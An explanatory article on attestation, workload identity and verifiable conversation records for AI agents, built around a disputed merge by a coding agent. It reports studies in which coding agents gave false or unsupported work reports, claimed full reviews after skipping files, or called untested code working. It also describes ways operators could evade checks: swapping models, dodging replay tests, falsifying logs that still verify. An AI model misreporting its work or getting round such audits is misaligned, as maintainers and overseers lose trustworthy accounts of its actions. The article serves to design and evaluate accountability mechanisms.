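# Attestation and verifiable conversation records for AI agents

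## What has to be checked about an AI agent, and by whom

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf through tools or online services, usually with a language model choosing each step. The person or organisation that runs it is its operator. Agents write software, book travel and make payments, and afterwards the people affected often have only the agent's or operator's account of what happened. Attestation and verifiable conversation records let other people check that account. An attestation is a signed statement about a system's state or actions. A conversation record is a structured account of an agent session, with its messages, tool calls and tool results. Most standards for either are drafts from 2026.

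A small example shows what has to be checked. The maintainer of a payments library asks a coding agent to fix a bug. Twenty minutes later, the agent reports that it ran the tests, they passed, and it merged the fix into the version everybody downloads. The next morning, the library charges some customers twice. The maintainer wants to know what happened and who should pay for it, and the agent's operator answers that the tests passed.

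### What a work report is worth

Coding agents' reports on their own work are wrong fairly often. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real developer sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). In one session from the same collection, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one tracked by the pull request (a proposal to merge a change). In another, the agent said its fix was already on a pull request that had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

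How often agents overclaim depends heavily on the task. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those runs its final reply either claimed a full review or did not disclose that it had skipped files. Agents do much better when the question is only whether they ran the tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) covers four coding agents. For the two whose tool calls the author could parse, the agent ran the test suite before its final message in all 288 steps. The study confirmed 13 overclaims in total.

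So it is probably rare by now for an agent to say "I ran the tests" when it ran none. The weak point is what the agent concludes from the tests it did run. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, although the file it handed in differed from every version it had run. If the coding agent in the payments case did the same, its tests did pass, but on a different version of the code from the one people download.

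Researchers found most of these false claims by comparing the report with a transcript of the session. Software can do much of this comparison. A detector built by Yang and colleagues caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. But the detector needs a transcript that people have reason to trust, and in the maintainer's dispute the only transcript belongs to the operator.

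### The claims inside the report

"I ran the tests, they passed, and I merged the change" contains, or takes for granted, five separate claims.

1. Which agent acted. The merge appears under an account, and a person or some other program may have had access to the same account.
2. What code, model and instructions were running. The operator may advertise one model and run another. Remote attestation, which rests on measurements of the running software, addresses this claim.
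3. What the parties said and what the agent did: which command ran, on which version of the code, with what output, and what went into the merge.
4. Whether the account leaves anything out, such as a first test run that failed. The name for this property is completeness.
5. Who authorised the action. The maintainer asked for a fix, and may or may not have asked for a merge.

Each can be true while the others are false. A perfect record of the test run is no help if the maintainer never gave permission to merge. *Trust by design* (Koon, 2026) makes a similar point about the tools developed against deepfakes, which establish that a file is authentic but cannot show what a system did or under whose authority.

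A recorded confirmation does not by itself show that an action was authorised. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window. The window logged a click under a user's account, but the firm's policy required a grant from the server that issues permissions. That server's log, which Zhao assumes to be complete, contained no grant, so the email broke the policy whatever the person who clicked intended. A click on "OK" in the coding agent's own window would not show authorisation either, because the agent's software recorded the click.

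"The tests passed" is also too vague to check. Zhao calls a claim auditable when four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The maintainer could instead say that the project's full test suite, as it stood on Monday, passed on the exact code the agent merged at 14:05, according to the test runner's own record. Evidence can then support or contradict the claim. If the runner's record for that hour has been lost, the verdict should be "undecidable", and the loss is itself a finding.

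### Who takes part, and who may lie

Six parties matter. Their interests differ, and so does what each could get away with.

| Party | In the payments case | What it might hide or misstate |
|---|---|---|
| User | The maintainer | Having asked for the merge |
| Agent | The coding agent | What it tested, and what the tests covered |
| Operator | The company that runs the agent | Which model and instructions it ran; what its log contained last week |
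| Model provider | The company whose model the agent calls | Which model answered under a given name |
| Tool or service | The test runner; the site that hosts the code | A request it received, or the result it gave |
| Auditor | Whoever has to decide the dispute | Its own independence from the party that pays it |

One company can fill several of these roles. A firm that sells a coding agent built on its own model is both operator and model provider, which removes one of the few outside witnesses to the session. An agent can give a false report without anything like an intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues count a reply as an overclaim when the agent's own transcript contradicts it, regardless of motive.

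*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the fullest attempt to say who should trust whom. It is an individual Internet-Draft (version 01, 7 September 2026), a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main internet standards body, but not endorsed by it. The design places no trust in the agent. The user's side, the agent and the services each write their own records, and shared identifiers let an auditor link them later. The record store is partly trusted, because the services' records can corroborate it.

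Kühlewind and Birkholz motivate their architecture with the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The traveller's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent, which had dealt with an airline's. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong, and so does not know whom to ask for a refund. They acknowledge that their architecture does not help if a service refuses to record what happened at its end, or if operators collude across all the roles.

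### Why the operator's log does not settle it

The operator in the payments case surely has a log, but in most agent systems the software that calls the tools for the model, known as the harness, also writes the record of the session. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that produced it. A language model read the source code and had to quote file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor also found none, and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. The paper's title refers to the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct does not prove it.

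Zhao's argument compares two possible histories of the same month. Suppose the operator claims that its agent never merges untested code. In the first history, every merge followed a passing test. In the second, the agent also made one untested merge, which the log omits. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both histories, and "supported" would be wrong for the second. This problem arises even though Zhao's model assumes that the operator may omit actions but never invents any.

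Logs are still useful. When Dai and colleagues gave language models the record of a run and asked what fault the agent had dealt with, the models named it in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. The maintainer should ask for the log, which may well show where the double charge came from. But a log is better evidence when it counts against its writer than when it counts in the writer's favor. *AgentSWE* found a similar pattern in agents' own reports. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

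### Hash, signature and nonce

Nearly every remedy rests on three pieces of cryptography.

A hash $h = H(m)$ is a short fingerprint of a file or message $m$, computed with a public function $H$ that anyone can run. The same content always gives the same hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to find two different contents that share one. If the test runner records the hash of the code it tested, and the hosting site records the hash of the code it merged, comparing the two hashes shows whether the code is the same.

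A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a message. The signer keeps a secret key $sk$, publishes the matching public key $pk$, and signs a message $m$ by computing $s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$. Anyone can check the signature with $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, s)$. The check fails if even one character of $m$ changes, and nobody can produce a valid $s$ without $sk$. If whoever runs a test on an agent signs the result, the agent and its operator can therefore pass the result on but can't alter it without detection.

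A nonce is a number that the checker picks at random and uses once. The signature $s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, n \,\|\, m)$ covers it, where $n$ is the nonce and $\|$ means "joined to". This guards against replay, in which an agent presents an old result again. A passing result from last Tuesday still has a valid signature, but it cannot contain a number that the maintainer's software chose a minute ago.

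A signature cannot make a statement true. Dai and colleagues tested this by having a coding tool, aider, keep a hash chain over its own record, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so that later edits show. They then made the tool falsify the record as it wrote it, dropping the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2025), a slide deck for an IETF meeting, promises "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior", and this result counts against that promise. Signing shows that the record is the one the signer made. Whether the record matches the behaviour depends on who wrote it, so Birkholz's draft with Kühlewind calls for an auditing service independent of the agent.

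### The protocols underneath

Agents already talk to services, and to each other, through standard protocols. Five matter here.

HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol, carries a request from a client to a server and a response back, each with named header fields and usually some content. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines it as stateless, so a server can interpret each request without referring to earlier ones. The agent's instruction to merge would typically reach the hosting site as an HTTP request.

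TLS (Transport Layer Security) protects the connection that carries such a request. It aims to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery (RFC Editor, 2026). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current text, became RFC 9846 in July 2026 and replaced RFC 8446. TLS protects a message only until it arrives, and on its own it gives neither side proof of the exchange to show an outsider.

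OAuth lets an application get limited access to a resource on behalf of the resource's owner. The maintainer approves the request at an authorisation server, the server issues the agent a token, and the hosting site accepts the token in place of the maintainer's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the next version, is still an IETF working-group draft (version 16, 3 September 2026).

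The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications with external systems. For example, a coding agent might use it to call a "run tests" tool. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Model Context Protocol (2026) published a sample call with the current specification, dated 28 July 2026. In that call, the client gives its name as "my-app" and its version as "1.0", but the request contains no evidence for either.

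A2A, or Agent2Agent, is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its skills and address, and then reports each task's state, such as "completed" or "failed". *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller cannot see its model, tools, memory or plan. If the coding agent had handed the testing to another firm's agent over A2A, it might have received the word "completed", perhaps with a results file, without being able to see how the tests ran.

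### Assurance layers

These base protocols are widely used, so a proposal that requires everyone to replace them at once is unlikely to be adopted. This has led to interest in assurance layers, which are optional mechanisms added on top of a base protocol. An assurance layer makes some claim checkable, and parties that ignore it can still communicate.

The base protocols leave room for communication to continue when one side ignores the layer. HTTP permits new header fields if recipients that do not recognise them can safely ignore them, a rule that comes up in a mailing-list exchange with Reschke (2025). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, two sides can use an MCP extension if both support it, and otherwise the connection works without it. Under A2A's *Extensions*, agents declare the extensions they support in the Agent Card and clients opt in.

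The mailing-list exchange jokes about a made-up header called "If-YouFeelLikeIt" because a client cannot count on a server to honour a field it need not support. A party with something to hide can likewise decline to use an assurance layer, and from outside this looks the same as never having installed it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest explicitly recording that evidence is absent, which at least lets an auditor ask about it.

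*What does a checker gain if both sides use the layer?* The answer has to name the claim and the party the checker still has to trust. Suppose the test runner returns an extra header with a signature over the hash of the code, the result and a nonce from the maintainer's software. If that software ignores the header, the agent can still merge and nothing breaks. If it checks the header, the maintainer learns that the holder of the runner's key reported a pass for exactly this code after the software sent the nonce. The maintainer still has to trust the runner and does not know whether the tests were any good, whether an earlier run failed, or who told the agent to merge.

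## Proving which agent is acting

In the payments case, several programs may share the account that made the merge. Such sharing is common. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, and the rest let them use people's credentials.

An API key is a bearer token, so it works for whoever presents it. If the merge was made with the coding agent's API key, it could have come from the agent, a colleague's script, or a thief who found the key in a log file. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, IETF working-group draft, version 08, July 2026) points out that bearer tokens leak into logs.

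A safer credential contains a public key and works only with a fresh signature from the matching private key. The agent sends the signature but keeps the private key, so a copy of the credential is useless by itself. This is called proof of possession.

### From key pair to signed request

WIMSE is the IETF working group behind that draft. It deals with workloads, meaning software that runs for a specific purpose, and an AI agent is one kind of workload. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, define the credential (working-group draft, editors' copy of June 2026). An agent typically gets one and uses it like this:

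1. The agent's software generates a private key $sk_A$ and a public key $pk_A$.
2. It sends $pk_A$ to an issuer, with something to show what it is. This could be a bootstrap credential that the cloud platform gave it at start-up.
3. The issuer checks this and signs a token $T$, which contains the agent's name, $pk_A$ and an expiry time.
4. For each request $m$, the agent computes $s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_A, m \,\|\, t \,\|\, r)$, where $t$ is the time and $r$ is a nonce, which here the agent picks itself. It sends all of these along with $T$.
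5. The service checks the issuer's signature on $T$ and the expiry time, takes $pk_A$ out of $T$, and uses it to check $s$. It then decides separately whether an agent of this name may do what it asks.

The sample token that Campbell and colleagues print is for a workload named `wimse://example.com/specific-workload` and lasts exactly one hour.

A thief who copies only the token gains nothing, because the draft forbids its use as a bearer token. A thief who also captures a signature can repeat the signed request until the signature expires, usually within minutes, unless the service rejects reused nonces. A thief who has the private key can make any request in the agent's name until the token expires, usually within hours.

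Salowey and colleagues also allow the platform surrounding the agent's software to generate and manage the agent's key. Whoever runs that platform can then sign as the agent.

An agent can also prove possession when it opens a TLS connection, using a certificate in place of the token. But a company's gateway often ends the TLS connection and opens a new one to the service behind it, which leaves that service without proof of who called. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) has the agent sign the HTTP request itself, so the proof survives the gateway (working-group draft, version 08, October 2026). The hosting site can also store the signed merge request and the token, and show both to an auditor if there is a dispute.

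The token is sent in a new HTTP header, so a service can accept it alongside ordinary bearer tokens while its callers switch over. Meanwhile, a stolen bearer token still works unless the service refuses bearer tokens from callers that have switched.

### Who vouches for the name

Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a token with the name "coding agent", so the service needs to know which issuers to trust for which names. In WIMSE, every name belongs to a trust domain, usually an organisation's internet domain, and the service keeps a list of the issuer keys it accepts for each domain. It must get those keys through a separate secure channel. If it fetched them from an address inside the token, an impostor could set up an issuer and supply both the token and the keys.

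In the payments case, the issuer would most likely belong to the operator. The signed merge request, like the operator's log, would then be stronger evidence against the operator than for it. The operator could hardly deny that something under its control asked for the merge, but the request would be weak evidence that the coding agent did, because the operator can give the name "coding agent" to any program.

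SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an older standard built on the same idea, and WIMSE credentials can contain SPIFFE names. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) recommends SPIFFE for agents inside companies. SPIFFE's reference software, SPIRE, runs a helper process on each machine. The helper sends a server a report on the machine and the programs running on it. The server checks the report against its policy, and the helper passes the resulting credentials to the right programs.

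An agent's controller can create a decentralised identifier (DID) without a central issuer and publish the public keys that go with it. A service can then recognise a key holder it has dealt with before, but to trust one it hasn't dealt with, it needs credentials about the identifier signed by other parties. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a research design, the code's distributor signs a credential for each skill the agent has installed, and the operator of an outside service signs one for each tool the agent calls. Each credential contains the agent's DID, so another agent cannot pass off a copy as its own. In the payments case, the company behind the test runner would be an outside witness, because it would have signed a statement that this agent uses its service.

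The publisher of an A2A Agent Card can sign the card. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the signature establishes only integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the card since the publisher signed it. It does not show that the agent has the skills listed on the card, or that the program answering at the listed address is the one described.

| Carrier | Who vouches | What name it binds | How to withdraw it |
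|---|---|---|---|
| WIMSE or SPIFFE credential | The issuer for the trust domain, often the operator itself | One workload name | The issuer stops renewing it, and it expires within hours |
| Decentralised identifier | Nobody at first; later, whoever signs credentials about it | An identifier that the controller created | The controller retires the key, by a method that varies with the type of DID; other parties withdraw their own credentials |
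| Signed Agent Card | The publisher | The agent's description, skills and address | The publisher replaces the card or retires its signing key; a client with an old copy may not notice |

Revocation is weak in all three. Campbell and colleagues concede that tokens like theirs generally can't be revoked on demand, which is why they keep the lifetimes short. If the maintainer reports the double charges at 9:00 and the issuer immediately stops renewing tokens, a one-hour token issued at 8:59 still works until 9:59. A hosting site can act faster by blocking the agent's name in its own access rules.

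### Credentials that only approved software can get

An issuer can require more than a bootstrap credential. *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz, 2025) proposes that the issuer release a credential only to software that has passed remote attestation. This individual draft (version 00, 20 October 2025) expired in April 2026.

The agent's software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The hardware signs hashes of the code and configuration, and a service called the Verifier compares them with approved values. The agent generates its key inside the TEE and includes proof of the key in the evidence it sends to the Verifier, so the resulting credential works only for the software that passed the check.

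The draft lists four ways to arrange this. In three of them the agent makes its own key, and the difference is who carries the messages:

- The Verifier gets the credential from the issuer and returns it with its results.
- The agent takes the Verifier's results to the issuer.
- The agent sends everything to the issuer, which consults the Verifier.

In the remaining arrangement, the workload's owner prepares the key and credential in advance, and a key store releases the key only after attestation. The credential can arrive by an insecure route because nobody can use it without the key.

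With this in place, the service can learn something about the software behind a credential from the name on it. If an operator quietly changed the agent's program, the agent would fail the check and get no new credential. But under the draft, the "workload owner" decides which versions are approved. If the operator is the workload owner, as seems likely for a commercial coding agent, it can approve its own change. The maintainer gains real protection only if an outsider keeps the list of approved versions, or can at least inspect it.

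Novak and colleagues also want names to stay the same through authorised updates, so that a service's access rule for "Payroll Application" doesn't have to change with each one. But an unchanged name is unhelpful in an investigation. If the operator updated its coding agent on Monday night, the credentials from Monday and Tuesday can contain the same name, and the maintainer cannot tell from them which version made the merge.

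*Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, individual draft, version 02, July 2026) is a newer draft that shares two authors with the earlier work and concentrates on adoption. The service that receives the credential keeps accepting the kind it always has, and only the issuer deals with attestation. The draft's extreme example of a service that nobody can change is an ancient COBOL program. Under this design, the hosting site in the payments case would have nothing to install.

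The weak point is that the issuer checks the software only once, and the credential then stays valid whatever happens next. Novak and colleagues describe a running workload that moves from Germany to France and keeps a credential marked "Country=Germany".

### Adding the agent's tools to its certificate

An agent's abilities can change while its program stays the same. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that has a certificate for writing code and running unit tests, then gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its ordinary credentials remain valid, although it can now do things that nobody approved.

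Zhou's remedy is to put a hash of the agent's tools into its certificate:

$$H_{\text{cert}} = \text{SHA-256}\big(\{(\text{name}_i, \text{version}_i, h_i, \text{permissions}_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big)$$

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, the list has a fixed order and format, and $h_i$ is the hash of tool $i$'s source code. When the agent asks for access, the checker recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. If the two hashes differ, the checker refuses access, and a person or organisation has to authorise a new certificate. The certificate fits into an optional field of an A2A Agent Card, so agents that do not support it can ignore it.

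Zhou tested the design on a research assistant made up of a coordinator and four specialist agents, with real calls to Claude models. In 90 ordinary runs with 630 tool calls, the checks raised no false alarms. Zhou then staged seven attacks, and the system detected all of them. The certificate checks caught five: an extra tool, a tool with altered code, a different model, a sub-agent without a valid certificate, and a delegation that went too deep. A hash chain exposed tampering with the log, and rerunning the model exposed a faked output. OAuth alone detected none of the seven. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to runs that lasted about a minute.

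These results show that the checks work as Zhou designed them to, but they are weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because each attack broke a rule that the system already checked for. Zhou also assumes that only agents can be dishonest, not the people, companies and certificate authorities around them. In the payments dispute, however, the operator is a suspect. If its software reports the list of tools, it can report the approved list whatever the agent is really using. A test runner or hosting site could run the check independently, but it would see only the calls that reach it.

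For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the vendor can change the code without changing the hash. Tool updates also require re-signing, about 520 times a year for ten tools updated weekly. Zhou suggests reducing this by approving a range of versions, but a certificate that accepts any 2.x release of a tool cannot also tie the tool to specific code.

The biggest gap for a coding agent is the command line. Zhou acknowledges that knowing an agent can execute code is not enough to predict what code it will execute. The coding agent in the payments case almost certainly had a command line, and its tool hash would have been the same whether it ran the tests or deleted them.

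### A different model behind the same name

Most agents call a model run by another company over the internet. The model is then outside the process that holds the key, so the operator can switch to a cheaper one while every signature stays valid. Attestation of the agent's own software shows at most which model the software was set up to call.

Zhou's certificate includes the model's provider, name and version. In the test, the checker caught an agent that called Claude Haiku 4.5 although its certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4. This worked because the checker could see which model the agent had called. An operator that calls a different model but reports the certified one would pass.

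For that case, Zhou proposes replay, in which a checker reruns the declared model on the recorded input and compares the two outputs. Replay works well against crude substitutions. In a separate experiment, Zhou trained hidden backdoors into three open models, and ten test prompts exposed them about 99% of the time.

A more careful operator could use the right model for most requests. If $n$ randomly chosen requests all pass, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ the share of requests on which the model gives a clearly different output is at most

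$$\varepsilon = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

With 50 checks and 99% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 9%. An agent that handles 1,000 merges a year could use another model for about 90 of them and still pass. The formula also assumes that the checks look like ordinary requests. An operator that can recognise a check will use the right model for it.

Some models also fail to reproduce their own answers. Zhou scored how closely two outputs match, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. Outputs from different models averaged 0.114. Repeated runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, so a substitute would be easy to detect. Repeated runs of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, scored only 0.169, so it is very hard to tell an honest rerun from a substitute.

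### Many copies under one name

An operator may run hundreds of copies of its coding agent at once. Salowey and colleagues let each trust domain decide whether a name refers to a service, a workload or a single running copy. They also describe gateways that replace a detailed internal name with a general one before a request leaves the company, to hide how its systems are arranged. The hosting site would then see only the general name, and the maintainer could not tell which session made the merge.

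Copies can share a name with little harm if each has its own key, because the hosting site can record the public key from each token and the operator's records can show which copy held it. If the copies also share a key, these records can't show which copy acted. Novak and colleagues allow shared keys, though they call the practice "unorthodox", because hundreds of copies may start at the same moment and separate credential requests would look like an attack to an outside issuer. *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, individual draft, April 2026) defines such replicas as functionally indistinguishable to the services they deal with. Services don't need to tell the copies apart while everything works, but an investigator does, because each copy had its own conversation.

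Signature counters can help detect unauthorised copies of an agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adapts WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, to agents. The key stays in hardware, and every signature includes a counter that only goes up. If a thief copies the key anyway, the service will eventually receive a repeated counter value. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, treats such a counter as a warning sign and advises against automatically blocking the agent unless the protocol has reliable rules for ordering and resets (individual draft, version 04, August 2026). Messages that arrive out of order can look like signs of a clone. Legitimate replicas that share a key can too, so operators must choose between sharing keys and having useful counters.

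### Who answers for the agent later

Suppose the maintainer's customers sue eight months after the double charges. By then the token has long expired, the operator has shut down that version of the agent, and another company may have bought its internet domain. This problem came up in July 2026, when the IETF discussed whether to set up a working group on agent communication. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record one participant's argument that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. The participant objected to the proposed group leaving identity to WIMSE and OAuth, because these provide "runtime credentials, not a durable owner". Another participant asked about ways to assign legal liability. The minutes record no direct answer to either participant.

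One remedy is for a person to sign the agent's certificate. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for agents that handle money, has the owner sign a certificate containing the agent's public key, the owner's public key, the agent's permitted actions, its spending limit per transaction, and an expiry date. Anyone who keeps a copy can show years later that the holder of the owner's key accepted this agent. They still have to show who held that key, which the scheme assumes the checker already knows.

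For companies, Bu lists as a candidate the vLEI, a digitally signed version of the Legal Entity Identifier, the code that banks and regulators use to identify companies. It would lead to a registered company, which a court can deal with, but it does not on its own show that a particular running agent belonged to that company. To show that, the hosting site would need four linked records: the signed merge request, the token with the agent's key, the issuer's key, and a dated statement from the company that the issuer was its own. Each already has a proposed format, but somebody also has to keep all four after the credentials have expired, and the operator has little reason to do so.

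The hosting site may know who owns the agent without knowing who asked for the merge. In *Agent Authenticator*, the user signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists what the agent may do, which services it may use, when its permission expires, and which actions need fresh approval. The maintainer could let the agent propose changes but require a new passkey signature for each merge. The hosting site could then refuse any request to merge that lacked this signature. A signature would also make it hard for the maintainer to deny having approved something. But a passkey prompt does not explain what the user is signing, so the maintainer still depends on the software that described the merge on screen.

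## Proving what code and model an agent is running

The hosting site may know who owns the coding agent and who approved the merge, but not what program did the work. The program could be an older release than the operator advertises, or a copy that an intruder has altered. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how AI and blockchain tools combine, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) remark that organisations fairly often claim to run one program when outsiders suspect them of running another.

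Remote attestation lets an outsider check, by comparing hardware-signed hashes of the loaded software with the expected ones.

### The parties and the messages

The vocabulary for attestation comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the IETF published as RFC 9334 in January 2023. The document has IETF consensus, but it is informational. It defines roles and leaves message formats to other documents.

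| Term | Meaning | In the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The system that produces Evidence about itself | The machine that runs the coding agent |
| Evidence | Signed measurements and other claims about that system | Hashes of the agent's code, model and prompt |
| Reference Values | What the Evidence should contain if all is well | The hashes of the approved release |
| Endorsement | A statement, usually from a manufacturer, that the Attester can measure and sign reliably | The chipmaker's certificate for the signing key |
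| Verifier | The party that checks the Evidence | An attestation service |
| Attestation Result | The Verifier's signed conclusion | "This machine runs release 4.2" |
| Relying party | The party that acts on the result | The hosting site, or the maintainer |

A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The hosting site picks a nonce $n$ and sends it to the agent's machine.
2. The machine's hardware computes $s = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_C, n \,\|\, m \,\|\, H(pk_A))$, where $sk_C$ is the chip's secret key, $m$ is the measurement of the loaded software, and $pk_A$ is a public key that the agent has just generated.
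3. The Verifier uses the chipmaker's Endorsement to confirm that $sk_C$ belongs to a genuine chip. It then checks $s$ and compares $m$ with the Reference Values.
4. The Verifier signs an Attestation Result that includes $n$ and $H(pk_A)$.
5. The hosting site checks the Verifier's signature and the nonce, and decides whether to accept requests signed with the agent's key.

The Evidence has to include the agent's key. Otherwise, the operator could collect genuine Evidence from an honest machine and present it as if it came from a different one.

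The Verifier and the relying party make separate decisions. The Verifier may confirm that the machine runs release 4.2, but the hosting site may still turn the agent away because it requires 4.3. The IETF working group's charter, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, puts formats for both sets of rules out of scope. The standards can therefore specify how to exchange measurements, but somebody still has to decide which ones are acceptable.

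Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the "passport" model, the agent gets a result from the Verifier and shows it to any service that asks. In the "background-check" model, the agent gives its Evidence to the service, which forwards it to a Verifier. In both models, the service has to choose which Verifiers it trusts. If the agent's operator runs the Verifier, the result is only the operator's own claim.

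### Measuring one layer at a time

A program cannot prove what code it is running by reporting its own hash, because a altered program could report the hash of the original. Birkholz and colleagues therefore separate the part of a machine that measures from the part being measured. In their example, each layer measures the next by hashing it before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application.

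The hardware can keep all of this in a single running value:

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

For an agent that runs its own model, starting from $m_0$ = all zeros, the chain might be:

$$
\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= H(m_0 \,\|\, H(\text{boot image})) \\
m_2 &= H(m_1 \,\|\, H(\text{agent code})) \\
m_3 &= H(m_2 \,\|\, H(\text{model weights})) \\
m_4 &= H(m_3 \,\|\, H(\text{system prompt}))
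\end{aligned}
$$

The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to it. If the operator swaps the model, $m_1$ and $m_2$ stay the same, but $m_3$ and $m_4$ change. Each component's hash is recorded by the layer below before the component starts. Software can add to the running value but cannot return it to an earlier value, so a malicious component cannot erase its own hash.

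$m_4$ shows only whether something differs from the approved setup. To find out what, the Verifier also needs the list of individual hashes. It recomputes the chain from the list, and if the result matches the signed $m_4$, the list is the one the machine recorded. If the Verifier doesn't recognize the third hash on that list, the operator has changed the model.

Each hash is only as reliable as the layer that computed it. In this chain, the agent's code would probably hash the weights and the prompt. If the operator edits that code to load a cheap model and report the hash of the advertised one, the third hash on the list will look right. The second will still look wrong, because the boot image hashed the edited code before it could run. To check the model, a Verifier therefore also has to recognise everything beneath it. Nothing measures the first layer, so the Verifier has to trust the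 manufacturer for that one.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

The owner of an ordinary server can change the contents of its memory, so they could load the approved agent, let the machine measure it, and then alter it. A TEE is meant to prevent this. According to *TEE.fail*, a Georgia Tech summary of research on TEEs, current server products from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are designed to protect entire virtual machines or GPUs. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and one server can run many of them.

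GPUs do most of the computation when a large model runs. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) points out that a standard confidential virtual machine protects only the CPU's memory, so the cloud provider's software can still reach the weights and results on the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that addresses this. Software inside the virtual machine first checks the GPU's own attestation of its identity, firmware version and confidential-computing features. The virtual machine and the GPU then encrypt everything that passes between them, and the GPU rejects requests from anywhere else. Without Evidence from the GPU, the Verifier could confirm that the right weights were loaded but would not know whether the host had interfered with the answers.

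Attestation can also help model owners protect their weights. Birkholz and colleagues list a use in which a manufacturer puts an encrypted model on customers' devices and releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. A model provider could use the same arrangement to let other companies run its model without letting them copy the weights. An outsider needs only the weights' hash to check which model is running.

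### Measured and asserted claims

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a standard format for attestation claims, published as RFC 9711 in April 2025. It has no claims specific to AI. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes a set of them (individual draft, version 01, 23 February 2026, expired 27 August 2026). One signature covers all the claims in a token, but they differ greatly in the strength of the evidence supporting them.

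| Claim | Content | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash; architecture hash | Hashes of the model file and of its computational graph | Measurement, if a trusted layer below the agent computes them |
| Input policy hash | Hash of the rules on what input the model may receive | Measurement of the rules, but not of whether the agent follows them |
| Model ID; owner ID | Names | Assertion |
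| Training data ID; training regions; privacy parameter | A name, country codes and a number | Assertion |
| Data retention policy | "none", "session" or "24h", for example | Assertion |
| Capabilities; allowed APIs | Lists of functions and addresses | Assertion |
| Software bill of materials | A link to, a hash of, or an extract from a list of the software the agent depends on | A hash identifies the list; the list's accuracy is an assertion |

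Only three of the eleven core claims have to be hashes. The claims about training are the weakest, because training happened earlier, usually on other machines, and the machine that runs the model cannot observe it. Messous and colleagues write that a telecom agent "should prove" that its training data complied with European privacy law. Their token would support this with a list of countries and a differential-privacy parameter, a number that limits how much any one training record can affect the model. These statements are useful for holding someone accountable, but a signature on them proves only who made them. They would not carry much weight unless the party that trained the model signed them.

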